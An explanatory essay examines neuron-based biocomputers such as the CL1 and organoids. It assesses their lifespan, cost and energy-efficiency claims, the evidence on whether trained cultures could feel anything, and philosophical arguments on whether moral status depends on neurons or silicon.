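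Cultures in a CL1 stay alive for up to six months under ideal conditions, according to Jacobs. Scientific American reports that FinalSpark's organoids last about 100 days on average, up from a few hours in the company's first experiments. At that rate, a stock of 2,000 to 3,000 organoids loses 20 to 30 a day.

Neurons themselves can last much longer. Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard has organoids that are seven years old, and the neurons in its five-year-old ones resemble those of a kindergarten child. Experienced scientists check on the organoids every day, and Arlotta told Zimmer that a mistake could ruin years of work. The organoids also grew without outside stimulation. It's not clear that neurons would survive for years on a chip that sends current through them, in a machine that customers run.

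A replacement culture has to learn everything again, so a short life matters more the longer training takes. If a culture lives for 180 days on the chip and spends the first 60 maturing, as those of Zhou and colleagues did, it has 120 days left to work. Refitting a reservoir's readout would use almost none of that time, but a month of training would use a quarter of it. Training could also take far longer than a CL1 culture lives. Thomas Hartung, one of the leaders of the Johns Hopkins programme, told Spichak (2026), in *Biocomputing*, that a living system that learns might need several years of training, much as people do, which would limit its uses.

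Drift makes training harder. Fred Jordan, a co-founder of FinalSpark, considers training the field's biggest challenge, and he told Spichak that organoids keep firing even with no input.

Variation between cultures adds to the work. Arlotta and others have recipes that reliably produce near-identical organoids, yet Agarwal (2025), in *Scientists want to build 'living' computers*, reports that no two organoids behave the same way. Both can be true, because a recipe can control which types of cell appear without controlling how they connect. Flat cultures vary too. Zhou and colleagues first put the stimulating and recording regions on opposite sides of the chip, but the neurons' uneven coverage made this limiting, so they moved the stimulation to the centre. Their best stimulation settings did carry over to new cultures, so a company might be able to reuse its settings. Linking several cultures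 and combining their outputs by vote can hide some of the variation, but this requires more tissue.

Guo regards the death of organoids as a typical engineering problem. But Tony Zador, a computational neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, calls organoid-based AI "fundamentally misguided". He argues that neurons evolved for particular biological tasks and can't serve as an all-purpose computer. If Zador is right, keeping the tissue alive for longer wouldn't change that. The experiments so far can't settle this, but they give him some support, since cultures have learned only very simple tasks and usually forgotten them.

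### What a brain's worth of neurons would cost

A single CL1 costs about $35,000, and the price falls to $20,000 a unit in a rack of 30, or $600,000 for the rack. Cortical Labs began shipping the first 115 in 2025. Even the 1,000 or so units that the company has talked about for Singapore would have 200 million neurons in total, at 200,000 each, or about 0.2% as many as a human brain. FinalSpark had raised its rental price from the original $500 a month to $1,000 by July 2025.

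At the rack price, a CL1 neuron costs 10 cents. Matching the number of neurons in a human brain would take 430,000 units and cost $8.6 billion. If each culture lasted six months, staff would have to replace about 2,400 cultures a day. Zhou and colleagues changed half the fluid three times a week while their cultures matured, or about 26 times per culture. A factory could automate this work, but Scientific American reports that organoid computing has no standardised manufacturing system.

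### Watts per neuron

The brain uses about 20 watts, or 0.23 billionths of a watt per neuron. A 30-unit CL1 rack uses 850 to 1,000 watts, according to Jacobs, or about 30 watts per unit. With 200,000 neurons in each unit, that is 140 to 170 millionths of a watt per neuron, about 600,000 to 700,000 times as much as in the brain.

Over two days, Zhou and colleagues took 96,186 power readings from 67 CL1s in normal use. The median was 22.7 watts, and 98% of readings fell between 10.6 and 25.5. They don't give the number of neurons in those units, which makes a large difference to the result. Their own mixed cultures had 200,000 neurons, half of them hippocampal, and their cortical cultures left out that half. The 20-unit Singapore rack reportedly has 16 million neurons, or 800,000 per unit.

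| Power per unit | Neurons per unit | Power per neuron, compared with a brain | Power for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28–33 W (rack figure) | 200,000 | 610,000–720,000 times | 12–14 MW |
| 22.7 W (measured) | 200,000 | 490,000 times | 9.8 MW |
| 22.7 W (measured) | 100,000 | 980,000 times | 19.5 MW |
| 22.7 W (measured) | 800,000 | 120,000 times | 2.4 MW |

Even in the most favourable row, the system needs more than 100,000 times a brain's power. These figures leave out the energy used to incubate the cultures as they mature, make the fluid, cool the building and power any outside computer that runs the game or trains the decoder.

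Zhou and colleagues compare the CL1 with a workstation for AI work, which draws 579 to 641 watts, about 27 times as much as the CL1. But the workstation also does far more computing. They argue, reasonably, that the usual measure of efficiency, arithmetic operations per watt, doesn't apply to neurons, because neurons don't do arithmetic in that sense.

Comparing energy per task avoids this problem. In the grid study, a culture needed 15 to 30 minutes for its 150 moves, which at 22.7 watts takes about 6 to 11 watt-hours. The DQN needed 600 or more moves to catch up, but an ordinary computer can simulate those in seconds and would use well under one watt-hour, even at 100 watts. So the software almost certainly used less energy on this task, even though the cultures needed fewer moves. This comparison leaves out the long searches for good settings on both sides.

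### Where the ten-billion-fold saving comes from

Published estimates of the energy savings are very large. Agarwal reports that biocomputing could cut AI's energy use by a factor of 1 million to 10 billion, and attributes the figure to research at Johns Hopkins. Cuthbertson, in *Are living brain computers the solution to AI’s biggest problem?*, quotes a researcher who calls living neurons a million times more energy efficient than silicon. Jordan at FinalSpark aims to produce AI using 100,000 times less energy than it takes to train a leading model.

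Both of Agarwal's numbers appear in the 2023 paper by Smirnova and colleagues. For the first, they compared a human brain with Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer. They estimated that each performs about a billion billion operations a second, with Frontier using 21 megawatts and the brain using 20 watts, about a millionth as much.

They got the second number, 10 billion, by multiplying an advantage in power by an advantage in learning. They put the learning advantage at more than a million because people learn a simple task, judging whether two things are the same or different, from about 10 examples, while machines had failed to learn it from 10 million. Multiplying that by the millionfold advantage in power would give a trillion. The 10 billion seems to come from a different power comparison in the same passage, between a computing cluster at a million watts and a whole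 human body at 100 watts. That gives an advantage of 10,000, which multiplied by a million is 10 billion.

Neither calculation uses measurements from an organoid. Both assume that an organoid is as efficient as a complete, healthy brain inside a body that feeds, warms and cools it. The learning figure is also dated, because it uses machine results from 2011 and 2018, and it is based on only one kind of task.

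In another of the paper's examples, however, a person and a computer program use similar amounts of energy to master the same game. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at the board game Go, took about 40 billion joules to train, which the paper compares with what an active adult's body uses in a decade. A person takes roughly that long to become a top Go player. This comparison counts the energy used by the whole body. The brain alone, at 20 watts, would use about a sixth as much energy over the decade as AlphaGo's training did.

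Agarwal's own example also gives a gap of less than a million times. Training GPT-3, an early large language model, took just under 1,300 megawatt-hours, about 370 times the 3.5 megawatt-hours a brain uses in 20 years. The gap is larger for newer models, but a company can also copy a trained model for any number of users. A set of CL1s with as many neurons as a brain would draw 9.8 megawatts at the measured median, and in less than six days would use as much energy as training GPT-3 did.

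Smirnova and colleagues were more careful than the coverage. They wrote that the comparisons were only illustrations and that a real organoid computer's power demands would be very different from a body's, particularly given how much energy cell culture uses to keep small organoids alive. They also expected that analysing the recordings would need supercomputing capacity, which the headline ratios omit. Later accounts have tended to drop these qualifications. Spichak, for instance, describes biocomputers as more efficient than any supercomputer, based on an analysis of rat brains that supposedly gives 30 watts. A rat's whole body uses only a few watts, and in any case the figure is for a brain and excludes the equipment needed to keep cultured neurons alive.

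### Would sharing the life support help?

The natural reply on behalf of living computers is that the CL1's power goes almost entirely into the box. If neurons in a dish use as much energy as those in a brain, 200,000 of them need about 0.00005 watts. The other 22.7 go to electronics, pumps and temperature control. A larger system could share these, so the power per neuron should fall as the number of neurons N grows:

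P / N = F / N + c

where P is the total power, F the fixed cost of the equipment and c what a neuron itself uses.

This is right in principle, and it doesn't require blood vessels, since one warm cabinet can hold many thin cultures. But about 98 billion neurons would have to share the fixed 22.7 watts that now support one culture to get within a factor of two of a brain's efficiency. Sharing that power among 200 million neurons would improve the efficiency a thousandfold but still leave it about 500 times worse than a brain's.

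Some of the equipment also has to grow with the tissue. If each electrode's amplifier drew only 10 millionths of a watt, then at the CL1's density of one electrode to about 3,400 neurons, the amplifiers alone would use about 13 times as much power per neuron as a brain does. With one electrode per neuron, they would use 43,000 times as much. A brain avoids this extra power use because its neurons communicate directly and only a small part of its activity has to pass in or out.

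There is no sign in the figures so far that larger systems save energy by sharing life support. A rack's advertised power is higher per unit than the median measured for individual CL1s, perhaps because the advertised figure is a rating with some margin. Each unit in the rack has its own life support, so there is little to share. Measuring the power used by a large incubator with thousands of cultures would be a better test than any comparison with the human brain.

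Cultured neurons would save energy on AI only if they did work that now requires a lot of silicon hardware, and none of the tasks they have managed requires much. Even a very efficient incubator wouldn't be enough by itself.

### Scientists who fear a backlash

Many of the people who developed brain organoids to study disease are uneasy about the computing claims and see them as an unwelcome development, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Brain organoid pioneers fear inflated claims about biocomputing could backfire*, a partial repost of a news report on the Asilomar meeting. The repost also reports that the US National Science Foundation and the military research agency DARPA have put millions of dollars into organoid computing.

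Pașca, who hosted the meeting, told Zimmer that "the P.R. has gone way ahead of what's been done" and that it is ludicrous to call cells in a dish intelligent. Zimmer gives the example of Biological Black Box, a Baltimore company that claims to be building "a new computing life form".

Part of the worry is that public opposition could lead to bans or funding cuts for organoid research, which depends mostly on public funds. These could also affect work on autism and Alzheimer's disease that has nothing to do with computers. The Asilomar Conference report warns that overstated findings damage the whole field's credibility and raise false hopes among patients and needless fear among everyone else. It blames researchers and university press offices as well as journalists. Undark (2026) also found researchers wary of a public backlash, including Lomax Boyd, a Johns Hopkins bioethicist and co-author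 of the 2023 plan for organoid intelligence, who wants the public to understand that the technology "is not Frankenstein".

Some participants at Asilomar doubted that organoid computing meets any compelling need. Smirnova agrees that living computers are far from the reliability and scale that mainstream computing requires. She told Agarwal that her team will keep using organoids to study and treat neurological conditions for the foreseeable future.

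## Is there evidence that trained neurons feel anything?

There is good evidence that neurons in a dish respond to stimulation and some evidence that they learn from it, but none that they feel anything. In *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch acknowledges that the idea of a sentient brain in a dish horrifies many people. He considers scepticism appropriate for today's organoids but thinks it would be unwise to dismiss the possibility that future ones could be sentient.

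### Responding, learning and feeling

A system responds if its input changes what it does, as a thermostat does. It learns if past input changes its responses so that it gets better at something. It is conscious if it has subjective experiences, and sentient if some of those experiences feel good or bad. An organoid could in principle be conscious without being sentient. Kataoka, Lee and Sawai (2024), in *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, expect that if organoids have any experiences, they will have sensations that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant before they have pain or pleasure.

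The Pong team used "sentience" for responsiveness. Birch advises against this, because in bioethics and animal law the word refers to feelings.

The game experiments measure only responses and learning. A culture's score rises when its spikes put the paddle in the right place more often. DQN's score rises in the same way and eventually much further, so a rising score can't be a sign of feeling unless the software feels too. Even a rat's spinal cord, cut off from the brain, can learn to keep a leg raised if lowering it brings a shock. Yet Birch thinks the idea that a spinal cord alone can feel has too little support to be taken seriously in practical decisions.

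Even a conscious brain does much of its work unconsciously. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch gives the example of someone holding a cup, who keeps adjusting their grip without noticing. Keeping a paddle in front of a ball is a similar kind of control. In an interview with Undark (2025), the philosopher Matthew Owen uses the example of a grapevine learning to grow up a trestle.

People watching the cultures play can easily mistake learning for feeling. Sean Cole, who programmed the Doom demonstration, said in NDTV's *Scientists Teach Human Brain Cells In Petri Dish To Play Doom* that he definitely doesn't think the culture is conscious. But he also said that it would shoot the first two enemies and then stop, "almost as if it were preserving itself". The neurons don't die when the character does, and the set-up gives them no information that they have a character. The reward settings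 or the trained software could explain why the shooting stopped.

### Is a miss a punishment?

After a miss, the Pong cultures received four seconds of random pulses. Scientific American describes chaos as the punishment and order as the reward. Psychologists call any consequence a punishment if it makes the behaviour before it less common. The pulses may well meet that definition, but it doesn't require the cultures to feel anything.

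Brett Kagan compares asking whether the cells like playing Doom to asking whether a computer likes or dislikes the reward function in a reinforcement-learning model, though he says it is tempting to think the cells do like it. He adds that the culture is less complex than an insect. His comparison shows that feedback can guide learning without being felt, but it doesn't rule out that the cultured neurons feel the pulses, because they are the kind of cells that produce feelings in a brain.

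The Doom culture has slightly more neurons than a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000. Birch thinks the possibility that adult insects feel is realistic enough to warrant precautions. The difference between a fly and a culture must therefore lie in how the neurons are organised. Neuron count is a poor guide to feeling in humans too. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has 69 billion neurons and the cortex has 16 billion, but Birch finds no evidence that the cerebellum generates conscious experience.

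A stronger reason to doubt that the pulses hurt is that a flat layer of cortical neurons lacks the structures that produce pain in an animal. When an animal is injured, special receptors respond to the damage, and nerves carry their signals to brain regions that combine them with other information about the body. Koplin and Savulescu (2019) point out in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research* that the brain itself has no pain receptors, but add that a conscious organoid could suffer in other ways, for example from sensory deprivation. If that were true of a game-playing culture, the hours between sessions might be worse for it than the random pulses.

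Scores could also improve without the pulses being unpleasant, if strong random stimulation disrupts the connections the culture has just used. Pain usually deters an animal from many different actions, and the animal can weigh it against other things. A hermit crab, for instance, tolerates stronger shocks before leaving a shell it prefers. Nobody seems to have tested whether a culture makes such trade-offs.

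The case for caution draws on people who were wrongly thought to be unconscious. *The Edge of Sentience* opens with Kate Bainbridge, who was unresponsive for about five months after her brain became inflamed at age 26. Staff presumed she was unconscious, but she later wrote that having fluid suctioned through her mouth was frightening and that she tried to hold her breath to escape the pain.

A culture can't report its experiences either. But Bainbridge's doctors had good reason to suspect that she might still be aware, because she had a whole brain that had been conscious for years. Owen, Huang and colleagues (2023) note in *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids* that organoids have no such history.

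### Brain waves, complexity and missing parts

Organoids resemble brains more than flat cultures do. In 2019, Trujillo and colleagues reported that human cortical organoids spontaneously produce regular waves of activity that resemble premature babies' EEGs (brain-wave recordings). According to Owen and colleagues, a machine-learning model based on features of the babies' EEGs from 24 to 38 weeks could predict an organoid's age from its activity.

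This suggests that some features of the activity change in a similar order as both kinds of tissue mature. It doesn't show that experience accompanies this activity, and nobody knows when, or whether, a human fetus becomes conscious. Croxford and Bayne (2024), in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, suggest that the pattern of bursts separated by silence may only prepare the brain for later development. They also point out that Trujillo's organoids were highly simplified and modeled a single brain region.

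Other researchers have grown organoids with light-sensitive cells that respond to light, according to *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders*. Some organoids therefore have sensory input, but this is only evidence that they respond to it.

The perturbational complexity index is a more promising marker, because the patient doesn't have to understand or do anything. Doctors send a magnetic pulse into the cortex and record the response with EEG. Software then builds a grid of places and moments, with a 1 wherever the response clearly exceeds the background and a 0 elsewhere. The index measures how hard the grid is to compress:

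PCI = c · log₂(L) / (L · H)

L is the number of entries in the grid, and c is the number of distinct patterns that a compression algorithm finds in it. H is the entropy, calculated as it was for the Pong cultures' spikes, but with p as the share of 1s in the grid. The score is low if the response stays in one place or is the same everywhere, and high if many areas respond in different ways. People typically score high when they are awake or dreaming, and low in dreamless sleep and under most anaesthetics.

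*‘Consciousnessoids’* (2021) proposes using the index on organoids and suggests that the research could make progress even if every result were negative. Croxford and Bayne object that nobody would know how to interpret the score. Researchers calibrated the index on people, whose reports and behaviour gave evidence of consciousness that an organoid doesn't provide. A threshold found with electrodes on a human head also may not apply to recordings from a few dozen electrodes under a layer of cells.

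Most organoids have no sense organs and no body. They also lack a thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex and between its areas, and a working brainstem, which switches the brain between sleep and waking. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* (Wood, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that organoids are nevertheless approaching an important stage of development. Their gene activity can match that of a fetal brain at 24 weeks. In a fetus, the thalamus connects to the cortex between 24 and 28 weeks, and some researchers think these connections make conscious pain possible.

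The neurons in Paola Arlotta's oldest organoids appear to have matured far beyond that stage. But an organoid that models only the cortex has no thalamus to connect to, however old it gets. Joining organoids can provide the missing connections. Researchers have fused thalamic and cortical organoids, which then grew connections in both directions, and Sergiu Pașca's model of the pain pathway also includes sensory neurons.

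### What theories of consciousness predict

Scientists developed the main theories to explain consciousness in brains, so applying them to tissue in a dish takes some interpretation. The table gives a plausible way to apply each theory.

| Theory | What consciousness requires | Flat culture | Single organoid | Joined organoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | A central network that makes information available to many specialised systems | No | Unlikely without specialised regions and long-range links | Possible if one part relays information to the others |
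| Recurrent processing | Feedback between higher and lower sensory areas | No: it has loops, but no such areas | Unlikely | Possible with sensory input and several linked areas |
| Integrated information | A causal structure that can't be reduced to separate parts | Probably, to a very small degree | Probably, to some degree | Probably, as one system or several |
| Midbrain theories | A midbrain that combines the body's needs with information about its surroundings | No | Only if it forms a working midbrain | Possible with a midbrain and suitable input |

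*What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* (Montoya and Montoya, 2023) applies several of these theories to the Pong culture, which it wrongly calls an organoid. It concludes that only integrated information theory leaves room for the culture to be conscious. The theory measures consciousness by Φ, roughly the extent to which a system's causal structure exceeds that of its parts taken separately. Montoya and Montoya infer that Φ is above zero from the culture's firing rate and its responses to the game. A firing rate can't show this, because unconnected neurons could fire just as fast and their Φ as a group would be zero. Their conclusion probably still holds under the theory, because cultured neurons form dense loops.

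Even so, it would tell us little about suffering. Owen and colleagues explain that, on this theory, an organoid feels pain only if its causal structure resembles the one associated with pain in a human brain. On the same theory, a single photodiode could have a trace of consciousness, and perhaps kidney organoids could too. Croxford and Bayne argue that anyone who takes precautions for organoids on this basis should also take them for thermostats.

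Wood and colleagues suggest that coordinated activity across an organoid's networks is already a step towards a global workspace. But a seizure also spreads activity across the cortex, and people often lose consciousness during one. A workspace has to pass specific information between systems that do different jobs, which is hard to demonstrate in tissue that doesn't see, hear or speak. However, Owen and colleagues note that, on some readings of the theory, a system of just a few units could have a workspace.

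According to Croxford and Bayne, Birch and Heather Browning argued in 2021 that the neuroscientist Björn Merker's midbrain theory would give reason to suspect consciousness in an organoid with a working midbrain. Croxford and Bayne reply that the theory requires the midbrain to combine signals from the body and the outside world, which an isolated midbrain doesn't receive. Connecting such an organoid to a body, or perhaps to a simulated one, would remove their objection.

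### Islands of awareness

In 2020, Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether there could be "islands of awareness", streams of experience with no input from the body or the world and no way to be expressed in action. A conscious organoid with no input or output would be one. Bayne and James Croxford have since argued that isolated organoids are poor candidates for consciousness.

Croxford and Bayne conclude that tissue with no history of interacting with the world through a body is unlikely to develop the organisation that consciousness needs. Every brain known to support consciousness has such a history, which helps to build the brain. For example, people born with cataracts in both eyes who have them removed after the age of ten have lasting difficulty perceiving shapes, while adults who develop cataracts and have them removed decades later see normally at once. Croxford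 and Bayne accept that a brain can stay conscious when largely cut off from the world, as in dreams, but a dreaming brain has already been shaped by interacting with the world.

Their other argument is that most theories of consciousness treat experiences as representations, and a pattern represents something only if a system uses it that way. Seaweed on a beach may happen to spell "dragon", but it isn't a word unless someone reads it as one. In an isolated organoid, nothing seems to use the neurons' activity as information about anything.

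Neither argument settles whether neurons that play games feel anything. Croxford and Bayne exclude organoids connected to a robot or computer from their argument, and say there may be a strong case for precaution with those. A Pong culture has input, output and a short history of interaction, though only through a few electrodes. It may use the pulses as information about the ball, since its response to them moves the paddle. This is less clear for Doom, where trained software may do all the interpreting. Kosik (2024), in *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet*, also expects closed loops and interaction with the world to raise the question of consciousness. Connecting tissue to a game therefore weakens one reason for thinking it unconscious, but isn't evidence that it is conscious.

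### Who has to prove what?

Wood and colleagues compare brain organoids to heart organoids, which start beating by themselves once they are mature enough. They ask why consciousness should be the one function that never appears if a brain organoid with several regions follows the same genetic programme as a brain. They think the burden of proof lies with the sceptics.

But a heart organoid doesn't circulate blood, which takes vessels and a body. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like beating, which the tissue can do alone, or more like circulation. Wood and colleagues argue persuasively that organoid consciousness can't be ruled out, but they don't show that it's likely. They concede that mature networks might be "empty houses", with the right activity but no experience.

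Another possible objection, which Owen describes in the Undark interview, is that perhaps the whole person is conscious, not the brain, in which case an organoid can't be conscious because it is only a part. That is a reason not to treat an organoid as a miniature person. But an organoid grown in a dish was never part of anyone's body, so it could still be a very simple conscious being in its own right.

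Scientific bodies have mostly agreed with the sceptics. Wood and colleagues report that the International Society for Stem Cell Research has found no biological evidence of consciousness or pain in organoids that would justify stricter review. According to *Ethical Challenges and Governance Strategies for Microphysiological Systems Technology*, a July 2026 review, the prevailing view among ethicists is that brain organoids are not yet conscious.

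Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural organoids and AI*, argue that speculation about consciousness distracts from more pressing problems, such as biased data and the safety of software that controls stimulation. They note that researchers have long worked with brain tissue removed from people and animals. This tissue can be larger and more mature than organoids and may hold stored memories, yet scientists generally don't consider it conscious. This is a good argument for treating the two kinds of tissue consistently, but it is weaker evidence about organoids because it rests on a general assumption about removed tissue rather than a test. Harris and colleagues also call the usual arguments that organoids can't be conscious because they lack bodies and senses too simplistic.

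### Birch's brainstem rule

In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), Birch proposes a way to make decisions without first settling which theory is right, by asking whether a system is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither. *The Edge of Sentience* defines a sentience candidate as a system for which the evidence shows a realistic possibility of feeling that would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough to identify welfare risks and design precautions. An investigation priority does not meet this standard, but further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions.

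Under Birch's brainstem rule, an organoid becomes a candidate for sentience if it develops or connects to a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. An artificial equivalent of a brainstem would also count. Governments could then ban making that type of organoid, either temporarily or indefinitely, or require an ethical review that weighs harms against benefits, as for research on sentient animals. Birch offers these as proposals for democratic debate and opposes indiscriminate bans on organoid research.

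The rule is meant to be acceptable to people who disagree about consciousness. Midbrain theorists locate the basis of feeling in the upper brainstem, while those who favour the cortex can accept that the cortex needs a brainstem to stay awake. Both groups agree that a brain-dead person isn't sentient. Niikawa and colleagues are more cautious and, according to Croxford and Bayne, would provisionally treat even today's organoids as conscious.

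None of the tissue in the game experiments has a working brainstem. A timer switched the pole-balancing organoids between play and rest, but it isn't an artificial brainstem because it only schedules stimulation and doesn't regulate how alert the tissue is. On Birch's definitions, flat cultures seem to be neither candidates nor investigation priorities. A joined organoid with several brain regions that learned in a closed loop could reasonably be an investigation priority, even without sleep-wake cycles.

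### Which findings would change the picture?

Under Birch's rule, sleep-wake cycles in a joined organoid would raise the most concern. Concern should also rise if such an organoid scored high on the complexity index, and if its score fell under several different anaesthetics and then recovered, with the cells still firing while the score was low. Harris and colleagues say worries about consciousness would warrant action if several indicators agreed. For suffering in particular, researchers could look for a trade-off like the hermit crab's. They could test whether the same feedback deters the tissue from different actions in different games, and whether a large enough reward outweighs it.

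Concern should fall if flat cultures score as high on the index as joined organoids, because the index would then probably be measuring something that networks of neurons do in general, whether or not they have the structures that the theories require. The replay test that the Pong experiment lacked would help show whether the random pulses act as a punishment. If replayed feedback worked just as well, the pulses wouldn't be a punishment even in the psychologist's sense.

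## Does it matter morally whether training happens in neurons or in silicon?

A neuron culture and a computer program can both get better at Pong through feedback on their hits and misses. Hardly anyone objects to training the program, while many people are uneasy about training the culture. A familiar argument in the philosophy of mind implies that the material alone can't justify the difference:

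1. Training can wrong a system only if the system has moral status.
2. Moral status depends only on the capacity for experience.
3. The capacity for experience depends only on functional organisation.
4. Therefore, systems with the same functional organisation have the same moral status, whether they consist of neurons or silicon.

According to *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research*, a being has moral status if it matters in its own right, so that its welfare, interests and choices carry weight. Functionalism is the view that minds depend on functional organisation, which is a pattern of cause and effect. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers specifies this pattern by listing a system's components, the states each can be in, and how each state depends on the input and on the earlier states of the other components.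 The specification doesn't include what the components are made of. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) describes versions of functionalism as the prevailing orthodoxy in philosophy and psychology.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. But it applies only to systems with the same organisation, and none of the programs that researchers compared with cultures was organised the same way as a culture.

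### Wrongs to other people

Almost by definition, training can wrong a system only if that system has moral status. If nothing matters to a system for its own sake, nobody can owe it better treatment, though training it may still be wrong because of its effects on others.

A cell donor who would have refused to let their tissue be used in a computer has a legitimate complaint even if the culture feels nothing. Qazinform's *Lab-grown brain computers spark new ethical debate*, a report on an article in *Nature*, says that most of the cells came from people who gave tissue for medical or biological studies and probably didn't expect it to end up in a computer. Some donors are particularly concerned about brain organoids, especially in commercial projects.

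If a donor never agreed to have their cells used for computing, that is a moral difference between a culture and a program, but it comes from how the cells were obtained. Neurons from a donor who did agree wouldn't raise this complaint, and an author whose books were used to train a language model without permission might have a similar one.

### Is experience all that counts?

Some people think human brain tissue calls for special care regardless of what it feels. In KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026), the bioethicist Insoo Hyun says of the brain, "It's the seat of personality and who we are." This is a good reason to be careful about which experiments to do, but a weaker reason to think that a dish of neurons matters for its own sake, since the dish has no personality. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* takes it as obvious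 that human neurons alone don't confer moral status. A view based on human origin would also protect the Doom culture but not the mouse organoids that balanced a pole, even if both had the same feelings.

A society could still decide that it has a special responsibility for human organoids. *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications* compares this to the legal personhood some countries have given rivers, which reflects what people value and doesn't require the river to feel anything.

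*A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) reports a proposal with four criteria for moral status: an evaluative stance, self-directedness, agency and other-directedness. Roughly, a being meets them if it cares how things go, guides its own conduct, acts for ends and takes account of others. According to the review, the criteria could apply to organoids that show evidence of subjective experience, so they seem to supplement experience rather than replace it. If agency counted without experience, a capable software agent would have a stronger claim to moral status than any culture so far.

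John Danaher's ethical behaviourism does not require inner experience for moral status. Iglesias explains in an Oxford prize essay that, on this view, a convincing performance can be enough. A chatbot would then have a much stronger claim to moral status than a dish of neurons that returns about half the balls in Pong.

Some people who put suffering first think that other things matter morally too. Peter Singer gives equal interests equal consideration, but holds that killing a chicken is less serious than killing a person, partly because people have different capacities from chickens and partly because others would grieve for the person.

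Most of these additions do not change the conclusion about neurons and silicon. Reasoning, planning and behaving convincingly are things a system does, so two systems with the same organisation would do them equally well. Only human descent and other people's attachments could distinguish an exact silicon copy from the original.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The claim that experience depends only on functional organisation is the most contested of the three. Chalmers defends it by assuming the opposite and working out what follows. He imagines a silicon system called Robot that has exactly your functional organisation but no experience.

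A surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every input just as the neuron did. Converters translate between the chip's digital signals and the electrical and chemical signals around it. The surgeon then replaces a neighbouring neuron, removes the converters between the two chips, and continues until no neurons remain. Your organisation, and therefore your behaviour, stays the same throughout. You begin with vivid experiences and end as a copy of Robot, which has none.

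Along the way, your experience must either vanish suddenly or fade. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would switch off your whole field of experience, and putting that neuron back would restore it. Chalmers knows of no law of nature with a jump like that, and any point chosen for the jump would be arbitrary.

If experience faded, there would be someone halfway between you and Robot, whom Chalmers calls Joe. Joe is at a basketball game and says the players' shirts are bright red, but he experiences only a washed-out pink. His thinking works exactly as yours does, so he is sincere, healthy and rational, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences and can never find out. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he rejects the assumption that led to it and concludes that Robot is conscious.

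A second thought experiment concerns what kind of experience a silicon copy of you would have. Suppose you see red where your copy sees blue. If the surgeon replaces your brain with silicon a tenth at a time, at least one step must change the colour noticeably. The surgeon builds a silicon backup for that tenth and adds a switch between the two. Flipping the switch repeatedly would make your experience alternate between two colours, yet you wouldn't notice, because your brain's functional organisation would stay the same.

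Chalmers presents this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. Even performing the switch experiment wouldn't settle the matter, because the subject would report no change whichever side was right.

According to Anil Seth in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Ned Block objects that the argument assumes its conclusion. If experience depends on the material, it would change as the material does, and people often fail to notice changes in their own experience. Chalmers replies that ordinary failures involve distraction or a malfunction, while his imagined subject is attentive and rational. This makes Block's position uncomfortable, but people who already doubt that experience and judgement always go together can still accept it.

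### Searle and the powers of the brain

John Searle held that brains produce consciousness through their specific causal powers, and that running the right program doesn't reproduce those powers. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters and gives perfect answers without understanding them.

Searle also imagined what it might be like to have your brain replaced with chips. In one version, your vision disappears as the chips go in. You know what is happening and want to tell the doctors, but you can't control your voice, and you hear it say, "I see a red object in front of me."

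Chalmers answers that the horrified thought would have to exist somewhere. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when they supported ordinary thoughts about basketball, and Searle would hardly say that the chips are horrified. Searle also suggested that replacement might cause paralysis. In that case, the chips wouldn't have preserved the organisation, so the principle wouldn't apply.

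Kanai and Ma (2026) reply to Searle's Chinese Room argument in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. They agree that shuffling symbols isn't enough for understanding. But they argue that if the whole room reproduced the internal causes and effects of a person who understands Chinese, Searle would have to say what was still missing. This is a fair demand, though it doesn't show that nothing is missing.

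### Seth and the chemistry of staying alive

Seth defends a form of biological naturalism in which only living systems can be conscious, though not all of them are. He starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and argues that its most basic predictions serve to keep the body alive. Every cell does something similar by continually rebuilding itself and maintaining its boundary, a process biologists call autopoiesis. A computer doesn't produce its own parts. Seth therefore thinks that what a brain does can't be cleanly separated from what it is made of.

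The chemistry of neurons casts doubt on whether chips could replace them, as they do in Chalmers's thought experiment. Neurons communicate partly through nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement might need detectors in an unmanageable number of places. Some spikes also seem to protect the cell from a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds, a function that would be lost if a chip copied the spikes without the chemistry.

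Functionalists can easily reply that if no chip can do everything a neuron does, then no silicon system has the brain's organisation, and the principle remains true. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with only systems made of neurons and similar cells being conscious. But this reply weakens the moral argument, because "same organisation, same status" would still be true but would not apply to silicon if silicon could never have the same organisation.

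A more ambitious reply is to treat the chemistry as part of the organisation. Kanai and Ma ask what metabolism contributes to consciousness and whether another material could do the same job. Seth accepts that properties of living matter that seem intrinsic may turn out to be organisation at a finer scale, but says that life would still matter if so. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, adds that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things.

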